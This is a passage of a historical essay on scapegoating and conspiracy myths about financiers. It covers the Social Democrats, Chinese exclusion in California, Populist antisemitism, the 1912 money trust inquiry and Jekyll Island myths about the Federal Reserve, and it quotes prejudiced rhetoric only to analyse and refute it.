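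The prediction was more accurate about industrial workers than about the groups it named, as Stoecker's failure in Berlin had already suggested. Workers with a union, a party newspaper and a place to meet had another explanation for their troubles and a way to act on them. This counts in favor of the Social Democrats' organizing, whether or not their theory of history was right.

The historian Lars Fischer is much more critical of the Social Democrats. In *The Socialist Response to Antisemitism in Imperial Germany* (2007), he argues that the party opposed the antisemites mainly as political enemies and shared many of their assumptions about Jews. Its writers generally accepted that there was a "Jewish question" and that Jews had a special connection with money. Franz Mehring, one of its most gifted journalists, was especially contemptuous of "philosemites", his word for liberals who defended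 Jews and, he thought, capitalism too. In the Cologne resolution, the party said that antisemites were fighting "Jewish exploiters" when they should have been fighting exploiters in general, so a reader could agree with all of it and still believe that Jews exploited people more than others did.

The Social Democrats treated Jews better than some of the party's writing would suggest. Paul Singer, a Jewish clothing manufacturer whom antisemites constantly attacked, led the party with Bebel for almost twenty years, and Berlin workers repeatedly elected him. The party voted for equal rights and put no measures against Jews in its program. Fischer's criticism therefore applies less to whom the party harmed than to what its members learned. They learned that antisemitism was stupid and would pass, but fewer learned why its claims about Jews were false. They would need those arguments after 1918,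 when a new antisemitic party began to compete for the same farmers and shopkeepers.

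## American anger at railroads and bankers, 1877 to 1896

Americans in the late nineteenth century shared many complaints with the Europeans who read Toussenel and Drumont. Railroads without competitors charged what they liked, crop prices fell for two decades, and a slump that began in 1873 put many people out of work. Two protest movements took up these complaints. The Workingmen's Party of California made Chinese laborers its main target, and within five years Congress had barred them from entering the country. The Populists were a farmers' party, strongest in the South and on the Great Plains. Some of its writers spread stories about the Rothschilds, but the party never proposed a law against Jews.

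### From railroad barons to Chinese workers

The same few men owned the Central Pacific and Southern Pacific railroads, which carried almost all of California's rail traffic. Several of them lived in mansions on Nob Hill in San Francisco. They had built their line across the Sierra Nevada with mostly Chinese crews. After they finished it in 1869, thousands of those workers needed other jobs, just as trains began to bring in cheap goods from eastern factories. According to *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act on the Economic Development* (Long, Medici and colleagues, 2024), Chinese workers made 50% to 75% of the state's boots and shoes in the 1870s, when four people applied for each job.

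In July 1877 railroad workers across the East and Midwest went on strike. A meeting to support them on a San Francisco sandlot ended with men attacking Chinese laundries, and several people died over the following days. Denis Kearney, an Irish immigrant who owned a small hauling business, joined the volunteers who used pickaxe handles to put down the riot. By autumn he was addressing crowds on the sandlot, threatening to burn the railroad owners' mansions and denouncing Chinese immigrants.

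He organized the Workingmen's Party on October 5 and claimed 10,000 members. The Center for Asian American Media's page *The First Blow* describes a party that cursed the railroads and attacked the Chinese as tools of the capitalists. The party's platform, which appears in Facing History's *Platform of the Workingmen's Party of California (1877)* (2023), aimed first to take the government out of the hands of the rich. Its second aim was to rid the country of cheap Chinese labor "by all the means in our power", on the grounds that such labor degraded other workers and enriched capital.

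In February 1878 Kearney and the party's secretary, H. L. Knight, published an address to workers elsewhere in the country. According to the American Social History Project's *A Labor Leader Rails Against Chinese Immigration (1878)*, they began with fraud, corruption and the "moneyed men" who had monopolized the land. They then accused employers of importing Chinese workers to undercut Americans, and went on to how Chinese people dressed, ate and lived. The address, titled *Our Misery and Despair* in one edition, concludes that "California must be all American or all Chinese." A minimum wage would have addressed the complaint about cheap labor but not the objection to Chinese people living in the state, which only expulsion could satisfy.

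Kearney and Knight also falsely called Chinese workers "cheap working slaves". Most came through contractors, often Chinese merchants, who hired out teams of men for short jobs and supplied their food and housing, an arrangement that suited employers. In June 1867 several thousand of them went on strike against the Central Pacific for higher pay and shorter hours, and gave in only after the company cut off their food. White workers who wanted to stop employers from cutting wages might have treated these men as allies, and a few labor leaders, mostly socialists, did see them that way. History Matters' *Fair's Fair* reproduces an 1878 editorial in which J. P. McDonnell, another Irish immigrant, attacked the demand for deportation in his newspaper, the *Labor Standard*.

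The Workingmen's story fits Glick's model of scapegoating badly. He expected people to blame a group they thought powerful enough to have caused the disaster, and nobody in San Francisco thought Chinese laundrymen ran the railroads. There was real competition for work, as realistic conflict theory would predict, and some white shoemakers probably did lose jobs to Chinese ones. But employers set the wages, and the party's remedy would have removed a man for being Chinese even if he charged more than his neighbors. Chinese immigrants were also a safe target for politicians because the law did not allow them to become citizens and vote.

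### The 1879 constitution and the Exclusion Act

Police arrested Kearney twice that winter for inciting riots, but neither arrest led to a conviction. He then campaigned for a new state constitution. Workingmen made up a third of the delegates who wrote it, the largest bloc, according to HarpWeek, a website on nineteenth-century American periodicals. A convention committee proposed banning Chinese immigration into the state and denying Chinese residents access to the courts, public jobs, licenses and property.

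The delegates adopted a slightly less extreme article, which barred corporations from employing Chinese workers, banned their employment on public works, and required the legislature to let towns expel Chinese residents or confine them to certain districts. Voters approved the constitution in 1879, and a federal court struck down the ban on corporate hiring the next year.

The same constitution created an elected railroad commission with the power to set rates, a sensible response to the party's original complaint. But the commission had little effect on the Southern Pacific, which remained the strongest force in state politics until Californians elected a reforming governor in 1910, long after the Workingmen's Party had collapsed.

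Its second demand was much more successful, because both national parties wanted it. The Democrats had carried California by fewer than 200 votes in 1880, so neither party could risk appearing lenient on Chinese immigration. In 1882 President Chester Arthur vetoed a bill to keep Chinese laborers out for twenty years, then signed one for ten. The House had passed the shorter ban by 202 votes to 37, and every western member of Congress supported it. Business owners were the main opponents, since they expected trouble replacing the workers. Congress renewed the ban in 1892 and made it permanent in 1902. It repealed the ban in 1943, when China was a wartime ally, and then admitted 105 Chinese immigrants a year.

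The people who had demanded Chinese exclusion were still angry after it became law. In September 1885 white miners at Rock Springs, Wyoming, killed at least 28 Chinese miners and burned their homes, and two months later a crowd led by the mayor drove the Chinese residents out of Tacoma. By then the Chinese had been scapegoated through both law and violence, which is the third degree of capture, while the same owners still held the railroad.

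### What exclusion did to white workers

Supporters of the ban had promised that it would benefit white workers. Long and colleagues tested this with census records for eight western states from 1850 to 1940. They compared how counties developed before and after 1882, separating those where Chinese people made up more than 4% of the population in 1880, the median share, from those where they made up less. If Chinese workers had been keeping white men out of jobs, white men should have moved into the places the Chinese left.

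The opposite happened. Exclusion cut the supply of Chinese labor by 64% and of white male labor by 28%. Manufacturing output was 62% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the number of factories and workshops was lower by more than half. The West was growing fast throughout this period, so these figures represent lost growth rather than declines of that size. White men also ended up in somewhat worse occupations. The only white men who gained were miners born in the state where they worked.

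Long and colleagues suggest that Chinese workers were hard to replace. When they left, employers also lost the contractors who could send a complete team to a remote site. Easterners were far away, and most of the shortfall in white labor came from men born outside the West, which suggests that people who might have moved there stayed home. Skilled Chinese workers may also have made white workers more productive.

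Chinese immigrants had not settled at random, so the counties they chose might have fallen behind anyway. To check this, the researchers looked at eastern counties that resembled the ones Chinese immigrants had chosen in the West. These eastern counties grew faster than others after 1880, so local characteristics alone do not explain the western slowdown. Work also did not simply move to neighboring counties.

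The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Many Chinese immigrants lived in old gold-mining districts, and the study controls for whether a county had a mine but not for how quickly the ore ran out. Its estimates also include the effects of every later restriction and expulsion, so they do not isolate the effect of the 1882 law. Censuses then recorded occupations but not wages. A 2023 paper by Hoi, which Long and colleagues discuss, followed individual American-born men and found that low-skilled workers' wages did rise after the Chinese left. Some men already in the West may therefore have got what Kearney promised, but most white workers did not.

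### What the Populists wanted

Farmers on the Plains and in the South blamed their troubles on railroads, banks and a shortage of money. The argument about money was the hardest to follow and became the most important. In 1873 Congress stopped minting the standard silver dollar, and after 1879 anyone could exchange paper dollars for gold. The supply of gold grew more slowly than the supply of goods, so prices fell. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for a dollar a bushel owed the equivalent of 1,000 bushels. If the price dropped to 70 cents before he repaid the loan, he owed more than 1,400.

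In his introduction to the essay collection *Populism*, Sheldon Hackney questions how badly falling prices, railroad rates and mortgage debt hurt the average farmer (Hackney 1971). An index of wholesale farm prices fell from 112 in 1870 to 71 in 1890, but the prices of what farmers bought fell further, and farm income per person rose. Western railroad rates were high but falling. The average mortgage lasted only about three and a half years, which limited how much falling prices could add to the real burden of the debt.

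These averages were little comfort to a farmer with poor land and no savings. By 1890 there were more mortgages than families in Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas. In the South, where there was one bank for every 58,130 people, a farmer who needed credit usually had to pledge his next crop to the local merchant. The merchant insisted on cotton because it was easy to sell, which left the farmer dependent on the price of a single crop.

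The People's Party, or Populists, adopted its program in Omaha on July 4, 1892. It demanded public ownership of the railroads, telegraphs and telephones. It wanted the government to coin silver freely at a ratio of sixteen ounces to one of gold, expand the money supply to at least $50 per person, introduce a graduated income tax and open savings banks in post offices. It also proposed low-interest government loans to farmers, secured by crops stored in public warehouses. Finally, it wanted to take back land that railroads held beyond their needs and ban foreigners from owning land.

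Almost all of this was structural criticism. Public ownership of the railroads would have addressed the complaint about freight rates no matter who had owned them before. The demands about foreigners are harder to classify. The land plank was mainly a response to British investors who held large estates, and it left immigrant farmers alone. But an accompanying resolution called for less "undesirable" immigration, and western Populists generally supported Chinese exclusion.

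The preamble was wilder than the demands. It claimed that a "vast conspiracy against mankind has been organized on two continents", in the text on History Matters, a teaching website, and accused the conspirators of deliberately shrinking the currency to enrich moneylenders. It named no one, so readers could fill in the names themselves, and many pamphlets suggested some. James Weaver, the party's candidate for president, received more than a million votes that November, according to Milestone Documents' *Populist Party*.

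### Seven conspiracies and an octopus

Sarah Emery, a Michigan campaigner for currency reform, published *Seven Financial Conspiracies Which Have Enslaved the American People* in 1887. Most of the conspiracies she described were acts of Congress, including the laws that set up national banks, withdrew paper money and ended the silver dollar. She claimed that in 1872 foreign bondholders gave a London banker named Ernest Seyd $500,000 and sent him to America to bribe Congress to abandon silver. Many other writers repeated this story.

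Seyd was a real person, but he wanted governments to keep using silver as money, so he would have been an unlikely agent of a plot against it. The story appealed to people partly because the silver dollar really had disappeared quietly. The Treasury officials who drafted the 1873 law expected silver to become cheap and left the coin out on purpose, and hardly anyone outside the Treasury noticed. When prices fell and people looked for the cause, they found a major change that their representatives could not remember discussing, and they called it the Crime of 1873.

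William Harvey's *Coin's Financial School* (1894) brought this account to a much larger audience. Its hero, a boy called Coin, lectures Chicago's leading businessmen on money and wins every argument. Origins' *Populism Persists* explains that the book presented the unlimited coinage of silver as the only way to undo the conspiracy against producers. One of its cartoons showed an octopus labelled "Rothschilds" sitting on the British Isles and gripping a map of the world. In Harvey's novel *A Tale of Two Nations*, published the same year, a London banker named Baron Rothe sends an agent to destroy American silver. Another character tells the agent that his "scheming, devious way" is "inbred through generations".

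The remark about breeding makes Harvey's novel a cabal myth in the full sense because it is about ancestry, while the octopus alone could be read as a crude attack on a bank. Like the Waterloo legend, the novel puts a Rothschild behind an event that had more ordinary causes.

Some prominent Populists also scapegoated Jewish bankers in public, although the party never wrote this into its program. Mary Lease, one of the party's most popular speakers, called President Grover Cleveland "the agent of Jewish bankers and British gold".

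### Bryan's answer

In 1896 the Democrats backed the coinage of silver and nominated William Jennings Bryan, a former congressman from Nebraska, for president. The Populists nominated him too. Bryan ended his speech to the Democratic convention by warning his opponents not to "crucify mankind upon a cross of gold". Jewish Currents' *Bryan's Cross of Gold* argues that this image, along with the speech's crown of thorns, fed old stories about Jews, money and the death of Christ. Bryan had told Congress that the Treasury should act for the American people and "not on behalf of the Rothschilds and other foreign bankers".

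That remark had some basis in fact. In February 1895, with the Treasury running out of gold, Cleveland had made a private agreement with J. P. Morgan and with August Belmont, who represented the Rothschilds in New York. Their group supplied gold in exchange for government bonds at 104½ and soon sold them to the public at 112¼. People could object to those terms without caring about either banker's religion. Bryan attacked the deal in the House, and a later campaign book, *Victorious Democracy*, reprinted his remarks as his speech on the "Rothschild-Morgan Bond Contract".

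Some Jewish Democrats were still uneasy. A week before the election, a group of them gave Bryan a badge at a rally in Chicago, and he replied to their concerns in his speech there (*Chicago, IL Speech 1, 1896-10-27*). He said he opposed Morgan's financial policy as much as the Rothschilds', and told the audience, "We are not attacking a race; we are attacking greed and avarice." He added that Jews, given their history, should sympathize with struggling people more than anyone, and that a Pharaoh who lives on other people's work can belong to any race.

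Bryan's statement of principle was about as good as it could be. It passes all three tests for structural criticism, since he objected to a policy, an opponent could dispute the policy's effects, and his remedy was a coinage law. He also had good reason beyond courtesy to mention Morgan, who had been the Rothschilds' partner in the deal.

Bryan's answer was weaker as a defense against the myth. He blamed the misunderstanding on his opponents, who he said had "tried to make it appear" that he was attacking a race, and did not mention that some of his own supporters were attacking one. He gave this answer to Jews who already knew that Harvey's books were wrong, when the books' readers most needed to hear it. Later in the same speech he mocked American financiers who could not think about money until they had cabled London for instructions. The joke was probably about Britain, but a listener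 who had seen the octopus would have taken it to be about Jewish bankers in London.

None of this shows that Bryan was secretly antisemitic. The historian Michael Kazin examined the letters that thousands of ordinary people sent Bryan and found antisemitism "quite rare". Bryan also spoke comfortably in synagogues and condemned hatred of Jews outright. But there is little sign that he or any other leader of the campaign went further and told audiences at silver rallies that the Seyd story was false.

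After Bryan lost, new gold from South Africa and the Klondike expanded the money supply, and prices began to rise within a few years. This counts against the conspiracy story, because farmers' prices recovered while the Rothschilds and Morgan were still in business. It is more consistent with the Populists' prediction that more money would raise prices. Over the next two decades Congress also created postal savings banks, introduced an income tax and strengthened railroad regulation, but it left the railroads in private hands.

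### Did Populism teach Americans to blame Jews?

Until the 1950s most historians wrote about the Populists as honest reformers. Richard Hofstadter of Columbia University disagreed in *The Age of Reform* (1955), parts of which Hackney's collection reprints. He argued that the Populists blamed villains for impersonal economic changes. He accepted that they had seen plenty of real corruption by railroads and that conspiracies do happen, but he objected to treating history itself as one long conspiracy. He also pointed to Harvey's books and claimed that the Populists and the paper-money campaigners before them had "activated" most of modern America's popular antisemitism.

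Hofstadter also wrote that Populist antisemitism was "entirely verbal". It led to no riots or exclusion laws. Readers often forgot this qualification, which marks the main difference between the Populists and the Workingmen.

In *Roundtable on Anti-Semitism in the Gilded Age and Progressive Era* (Koffman, Diner and colleagues, 2020), Hasia Diner attributes that difference to race. Congress excluded Chinese workers, but Jews counted as white, so they could immigrate, vote and trade freely whatever people said about them. Eric Goldstein, another participant, replies that Jews did face barriers, including to loans, jobs, homes and university places. He is right, but this does little to support Hofstadter's case, because bankers, college trustees and the owners of expensive resorts put up most of the barriers, and few of those people voted for Weaver.

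C. Vann Woodward, the leading historian of the South, answered Hofstadter in 1959. He thought that scholars alarmed by Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists had projected their fears onto farmers of the 1890s, and that prejudice against Jews was at least as common among the Populists' enemies. Norman Pollack went further in his 1962 article "The Myth of Populist Anti-Semitism". He presented the Populists as rational critics of industrial capitalism. According to Miller (2009), Pollack's 1962 book portrayed them as forward-looking and even "proto-socialist".

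In *The Tolerant Populists* (1963), Walter Nugent tested the charge that Populists were nativist and antisemitic by studying Kansas, the largest Populist state in the wheat belt. Immigrants made up a larger share of Populist state legislators than of Republican ones. In 1894 the party's state convention condemned the American Protective Association, the country's most influential anti-immigrant organization. Populists got along well with their Jewish neighbors. Nugent concluded that they used "Shylock" and "Rothschild" to mean oppressive finance, and that they attacked Christian bankers just as fiercely. Most of the writers who did refer to racial characteristics belonged to a splinter group that won less than 1% of the party's vote in 1896.

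Nugent's evidence about how Populists treated people is strong, but his reading of their language is less convincing. A Kansas farmer could say "Shylock" without thinking of Jews, much as Toussenel claimed to mean any trader by "Jew", but the word still reminded listeners of the old stereotype of the Jewish moneylender. The movement also extended beyond Kansas. Creech (2015), in *The Tolerant Populists and the Legacy of Walter Nugent*, largely supports Nugent but notes that tolerance was more complicated in the South and Southwest, where race was a constant issue and anti-Catholic language was more common.

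Johnston (2007) gives the fairest account of the evidence, in an essay also titled *The Age of Reform* that defends Hofstadter while admiring the Populists. Johnston finds almost no support for the claim that the movement started modern American antisemitism. Upper-class antisemitism was worse, and Hofstadter admitted shortly before his death that he should have said how common the prejudice was in cities. But Johnston also thinks Hofstadter's critics ignored too much. He relies on a 1995 study by Jeffrey Ostler, who found conspiracy theories throughout the Populist press and ordinary members praising Emery's pamphlet. The theories usually blamed British bankers, who did have a good deal of power over American credit, and only some portrayed those bankers as Jewish.

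Ostler worried about how the conspiracy story would be used later. A story about British bankers who secretly control the currency needs few changes to become one about Jewish bankers, and somebody who inherits it without the Omaha Platform has people to blame but no reforms to propose. Tom Watson, the Populists' candidate for vice president in 1896, is an example. Two decades later his magazines stirred up hatred of Leo Frank, a Jewish factory manager in Georgia whom a mob lynched in 1915. Watson's career shows that a Populist could turn to antisemitism, though one man's conduct after the party had mostly dissolved doesn't prove that the party was antisemitic.

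### How the charge served the reformers' opponents

Bryan had complained in Chicago that his opponents were using the accusation against him. His complaint had some merit, although his critics could cite real pamphlets. Nugent found that the splinter group responsible for most of the ethnic attacks in Kansas was very probably taking money from the state's Republican organization, which wanted to divide the Populist vote. That money would also have supported the Populists who made the others look bad.

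In the 1890s opponents more often called the Populists anarchists and socialists. *Wheat or What?* traces how this suspicion gave way to praise after the First World War and returned in the 1950s. By then several social scientists were using the Populists to explain McCarthy, which implied that popular anger at elites was dangerous in itself. In *Democratic Promise*, Goodwyn (1976) complained that Hofstadter had judged the movement's ideas without once referring to the planks of the Omaha Platform. Hofstadter's chapters describe the Populists' octopus imagery but omit the warehouses they proposed.

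In 1967, the political scientist Michael Rogin tested the supposed link between farmers' protest movements and McCarthy by comparing election returns from different periods. McCarthy's support came largely from traditional conservative Republicans, whose predecessors had voted against Bryan, and not mainly from places that had once backed the farmers' movements.

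## The money trust inquiry of 1912 and later myths about the Federal Reserve

The Populists believed that a few bankers controlled the country's credit, but they could not make those bankers answer questions. In 1912, a congressional committee with the power to do so summoned the leading financiers in New York.

The demand for an inquiry grew out of the Panic of 1907, when J. P. Morgan led a private rescue of New York's banks. Until then, the idea of a ruling group of financiers had circulated mainly among activists, according to *Money Trust*, a chapter in a history of the panic. In March 1908 Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin claimed that about 100 men dominated the nation's finances and had plotted the panic to settle grudges and advance their own interests. An inquiry could check how much those men controlled, but proving that they had started a panic on purpose would have been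 much harder, and the committee's findings did not depend on it.

### What the committee found

Arsène Pujo, a Louisiana Democrat, chaired the inquiry, and Samuel Untermyer, a New York corporate lawyer, questioned the witnesses. According to the House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913), they first sent questions to about 30,000 banks and trust companies. About 12,000 replied, most of them small. Most of the large New York banks refused, citing a law that limited who could inspect them. The House voted to change that law, but a Senate committee opposed the bill by seven votes to six. President William Howard Taft then declined to have the government's bank supervisor collect the missing information. The committee never learned what it had wanted to know about who had borrowed $1 million or more from the leading banks since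 1905.

The committee could still make people testify. Untermyer asked Morgan why he had paid about $3 million for shares in the Equitable Life insurance company that earned him less than $4,000 a year. Morgan replied that he had thought it "the thing to do". It seems more likely that he bought them because they carried control of a company with $504 million in assets. Morgan also denied having the slightest power in any industry and insisted that credit depended more on character than on money. His close associate George F. Baker, who ran the First National Bank, admitted that control of credit had become concentrated and said the concentration had gone far enough.

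Third, the committee counted interlocking directorships, which arise when one person sits on the boards of several companies. It listed every board seat held by the partners of J. P. Morgan & Co. and by the directors of four banks: First National, National City, Bankers Trust and Guaranty Trust.

| Type of company | Companies | Seats | Resources or capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 | $2.7 billion |
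| Insurance | 10 | 30 | $2.3 billion |
| Railroads and other transport | 32 | 105 | $11.8 billion |
| Manufacturing and trade | 24 | 63 | $3.3 billion |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 | $2.2 billion |
| Total | 112 | 341 | $22.2 billion |

These figures show that the same men sat together on many boards, but the group did not control $22 billion. The total included a company's entire capital even if the group held only one of twenty board seats. It also included rails, factories and buildings, and a railroad's bonds could be counted again as assets of the insurance company that owned them. Morgan's partners held 72 seats in 47 large companies. The higher count of seats covered everyone on the four banks' boards, including men whose main business was elsewhere.

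The committee had no doubt that a "money trust" existed if the term meant a "community of interest" among a few financiers, held together by shareholdings and shared directors. It said it could not show that there was a definite agreement to take control of the country's money and credit. Companies raising large sums had little choice of banker, because the leading houses did not bid for one another's clients. But the committee had no evidence that the bankers were using this power oppressively, and it could not tell without their records.

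The committee found no agreement to fix the daily interest rate on loans to stockbrokers, but added that the bankers could use their power over the rate "without leaving proof or trace". That may well have been true, but it came close to an argument that nothing could refute. Someone who treats an absence of traces as a sign of guilt has stopped investigating. The committee, however, used the point only to argue that nobody should have so much power.

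Four Republican members disagreed with all or part of the report. Three of them said the testimony had revealed a "dangerous concentration of credit" but not a money trust. The fourth, Henry McMorran, objected that Untermyer had picked out the largest banks and treated their occasional joint deals as proof of a common plan. He also pointed out that the number of American banks had risen from 10,000 to 25,000 in ten years, while New York's share of banking resources had fallen from 23.2% to 18.9%. Those figures are evidence against a claim that New York was taking over the country's banking, but they are less relevant to the market for large bond issues, which small-town banks could not handle.

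### Did the bankers help or harm?

Morgan's firm replied in writing three days before the committee reported. In J. P. Morgan and Co.'s *Letter From Messrs. J. P. Morgan and Co* (1913), the partners blamed the country's financial troubles on an outworn banking system rather than "the schemes of men". They also defended their seats on boards. Henry Davison, the partner who did most of the writing, argued that ordinary investors could not inspect a railroad for themselves and relied on a banker's approval. He added that a firm that abused their trust would lose its business.

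Economists have since tried to measure what the bankers contributed. De Long (1992), in *J. P. Morgan and His Money Trust*, compared large companies around 1910 and found that having a Morgan partner on the board raised the value of a company's shares by about 30%. De Long thinks it more likely that the partners improved these companies, by choosing capable managers and making it easier to raise capital, than that they simply chose good ones. For example, Baker's group would finance the telephone company AT&T only under a president it trusted. It chose Theodore Vail, who built a national network.

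But shareholders can also gain because customers are paying too much. Cantillo, in *Villains or Heroes?*, tried to separate the two effects using data from 1874 to 1913. Bankers who served as directors added about 20% to a company's market value. Cantillo attributes 65% of that gain, or about 13 percentage points, to collusion, mainly among railroads, and the other 35% to better management. Hannah (2011), in *J. P. Morgan in London and New York before 1914*, likewise traces part of the firm's higher profits in New York to insider deals and monopoly, which were harder to sustain in London's more open market.

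The historian Vincent Carosso (1973) concluded in *The Wall Street Money Trust from Pujo through Medina* that the attacks on the bankers were largely unjustified. He noted elsewhere that other directors always outnumbered Wall Street's representatives, which is a good objection to treating every board seat as control. But as De Long points out, this does not explain the bankers' fees. The bankers who created U.S. Steel in 1901 took about 10% of the capital they raised, and strong competition should have reduced such charges. The committee seems to have been right that competition was weak, though the bankers did do something useful, as they claimed.

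### Brandeis and the new laws

Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who advised President Woodrow Wilson, made the committee's tables famous. He had spent years opposing the Morgan-backed New Haven Railroad's attempt to control transport in New England. When he warned Boston bankers that the railroad was heading for bankruptcy, they told him they did not dare interfere with Morgan's favorite project.

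In a series of magazine articles that became a book, *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It* (1913), Brandeis argued that the bankers were only middlemen. He thought that although they were able and rich, their power came mainly from combining positions that ought to have been separate. He described an "endless chain" in which Morgan or a partner, as a director of the New Haven railroad, has it sell bonds to Morgan's firm. The firm borrows the money to pay for them from a trust company where Morgan or a partner is also a director, then sells the bonds to an insurance company with the same connection. The New Haven spends the proceeds on rails from U.S. Steel, where Morgan or a partner is a director too. At each step the same people are on both sides of the bargain, and most of the money belongs to depositors and policyholders.

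Brandeis therefore wanted to ban much more than shared directors between competitors. In his chapter on interlocking directorates, he also objected to a company's contracts with any firm in which one of its directors had an interest. He wanted bankers to disclose their commissions to bond buyers, an idea that Congress adopted in the securities law of 1933.

Wilson signed the Clayton Antitrust Act in October 1914. Section 8 prohibits the same person from serving as a director of competing companies, with separate rules for banks. A federal court later held that the government does not have to prove harm to competition under this section. Section 10 restricted railroads' dealings with firms that shared their directors, which in practice made bankers choose between sitting on a railroad's board and underwriting its securities. Regulation of the stock exchange, which the committee had also recommended,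 did not come until the 1930s.

Frydman and Hilt (2017), in *Investment Banks as Corporate Monitors in the Early Twentieth Century United States*, found that after Section 10 took effect, railroads with strong ties to their underwriters invested less, lost market value and paid more for outside money. The lower valuations might partly reflect lost monopoly profits, but that loss does not easily explain the higher cost of funds. Investors seem to have valued the bankers' supervision, as Davison said they did.

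The case for keeping competitors' boards apart is stronger. In *Collusion through Common Leadership*, Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager (2025) used unsealed court evidence to study secret agreements between employers. The probability that two firms colluded rose by 11 percentage points, nine times the usual rate, after they began to share an executive or director. But enforcement has been patchy. In *Anticompetitive Directors*, Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025) found interlocks at about 13% of the companies with the best board data, including cases where the link was an investor rather than one person. Texas McCombs reports in *Antitrust Crackdowns May Reduce Corporate Know-How* that a crackdown begun in 2022 led to at least 21 resignations, and warns that small companies in particular are losing experienced directors.

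### Who got the blame

Anyone who wanted to blame Jews for the money trust had a convenient target in Kuhn, Loeb & Co., a large investment bank whose senior partner, Jacob Schiff, was a Jewish immigrant from Frankfurt. The committee examined its deals and concluded that it was "only qualifiedly allied with the inner group". Morgan, Baker and James Stillman of National City Bank were at the center, and none of them was Jewish. The committee's diagram of bank and company ties, which DocsTeach reproduces, looks a little like the Populists' drawing of the Rothschild octopus, but its lines stood for recorded connections between particular institutions, and anyone could question whether a line belonged there.

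The members also refused to rest their case on the bankers' character. Baker had told them that the situation was safe because the right people were in charge. They answered that no man or group should hold such power, "be he or they ever so patriotic or unselfish". This criticism was structural, and so was the remedy, since a ban on shared directors would have bound Schiff and Morgan equally. It probably helped that the campaign had a realistic chance of changing the law, because people trying to pass a bill know their opponents will check their facts and so have a reason to get them right.

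Untermyer and Brandeis were both Jewish, and some of the bankers' defenders used that against them. A Boston weekly called *Truth* claimed that Brandeis was fighting the New Haven for Schiff's side in a struggle between Jewish and gentile bankers. When Wilson nominated Brandeis to the Supreme Court in 1916, opponents mostly accused him in public of unethical conduct as a lawyer, but some were blunter in private. George Wickersham, Taft's former attorney general, dismissed Brandeis's supporters as "a bunch of Hebrew uplifters". The Senate confirmed Brandeis by 47 votes to 22.

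These attacks suggest that cabal myths don't come only from angry critics of finance. In this episode the critics focused mostly on companies and laws, while some of their opponents imagined a Jewish plot behind the criticism. The prominence of Jewish reformers gave antisemites a way to dismiss evidence without answering it.

### The secret meeting on Jekyll Island

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, inspired a much more durable myth, partly because some of the planning for it really was secret. In November 1910 Nelson Aldrich, a powerful Republican senator, traveled by private railroad car to a millionaires' club on Jekyll Island, Georgia. A Treasury official, A. Piatt Andrew, went with him, as did three bankers: Davison of Morgan's firm, Frank Vanderlip of National City Bank and Paul Warburg of Kuhn, Loeb. They used first names in front of the staff and posed as duck hunters.

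Over about a week they wrote a plan for a central reserve bank that could lend to other banks in a panic. They hid their part in it because they expected Congress to reject anything Wall Street had written. The financial journalist B. C. Forbes described the trip in 1916, and in 1935 Vanderlip recalled being "as furtive" as any conspirator. Voters had good reason to resent this, because several of the men who would run banks under the new system had secretly helped design it.

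But Congress did not pass their plan. Under Aldrich's proposal, bankers would have chosen most of the directors of a National Reserve Association. The Democrats campaigned against it in 1912 and won. Carter Glass, a Virginia congressman, then wrote a new bill that borrowed many technical features of the Jekyll Island plan but gave public officials more power. Bankers still hoped for seats on the central board. In June 1913 Wilson consulted Brandeis, who advised him to keep them off it and to let only the government issue currency. William Jennings Bryan, by then secretary of state, wanted the same. The Federal Reserve Act, which Wilson signed that December, set up regional reserve banks under a board in Washington that the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

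Eustace Mullins left out most of this in his 1952 book on the Federal Reserve. Mullins, who also wrote an essay in praise of Hitler, was a follower of the poet Ezra Pound. Pound had broadcast antisemitic propaganda for Fascist Italy, and he encouraged Mullins to investigate the subject. Father Coughlin, the radio priest, had already attacked the central bank in the 1930s, but Mullins gave later writers a detailed plot. He claimed that international bankers had taken over American money at the meeting, and that ownership of the New York reserve bank could be traced through its member banks to London and the Rothschilds.

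G. Edward Griffin's *The Creature from Jekyll Island* (1994) reached many more readers and mostly avoided open hostility to Jews. Griffin described the Federal Reserve as a cartel that protects banks at the public's expense, a charge open to debate. But the book also has a chapter called "The Rothschild Formula", about financiers who supposedly keep nations at war for profit. Readers who came for the criticism of bailouts would find this old myth about a cabal a few chapters later.

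People who tell these stories all make the mistake of treating evidence from 1910 of who secretly wrote a proposal as evidence of who controls the institution that Congress created three years later. To show control, they would need to establish who appoints the people in charge, who outvotes whom and who keeps the profits, all of which is public information. Member banks own shares in the regional reserve banks, which is why people call the Federal Reserve private, but the law requires the banks to buy the shares, forbids them to sell and limits the dividend. Presidential appointees hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. Most of the earnings left after expenses and dividends have gone to the Treasury.

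The Federal Reserve remains open to criticism. Member banks still elect six of the nine directors at each regional bank, and someone who thinks that gives the industry too much influence can propose a different rule without appealing to a secret meeting.

In *Currency Wars* (2007), the Chinese author Song Hongbing used the myth to explain financial crises across the world. He claimed that private banks loyal to the Rothschilds ran the Federal Reserve, estimated the family's wealth at $5 trillion and repeated the old Waterloo legend. Senior officials and business leaders in China reportedly read the book, and it had sold more than a million copies by 2011. It appealed to readers in a country with hardly any Jews in large part because many of them remembered the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and worried about what foreign capital might do to their own economy.

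Song also connected the Federal Reserve with the murder of John F. Kennedy. In June 1963 Kennedy signed an order that let the Treasury secretary issue paper money backed by silver. Song treated this as an attack on the central bank's monopoly and a motive for killing the president. But Kennedy was phasing out the silver notes. On the same day, he signed a law that allowed the Federal Reserve to replace them with its own one-dollar bills.

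When scholars listed errors like these, Song answered that they were criticizing the book's details, not its logic or structure. Untermyer's witnesses could have corrected the committee's tables by showing that a man did not sit on a particular board, but it is hard to know what fact about the Federal Reserve would have changed Song's mind.

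## Ford, a German bank failure and Father Coughlin, 1920 to 1942

Henry Ford did more than any other American of the 1920s to spread the myth of a Jewish cabal. He was the country's largest carmaker and one of its richest men, and he owned a weekly newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*. From May 1920 to early 1922, the paper ran a series of front-page articles called "The International Jew". According to *This Day In History*, Ford sold the paper by subscription and through his car dealerships across the country.

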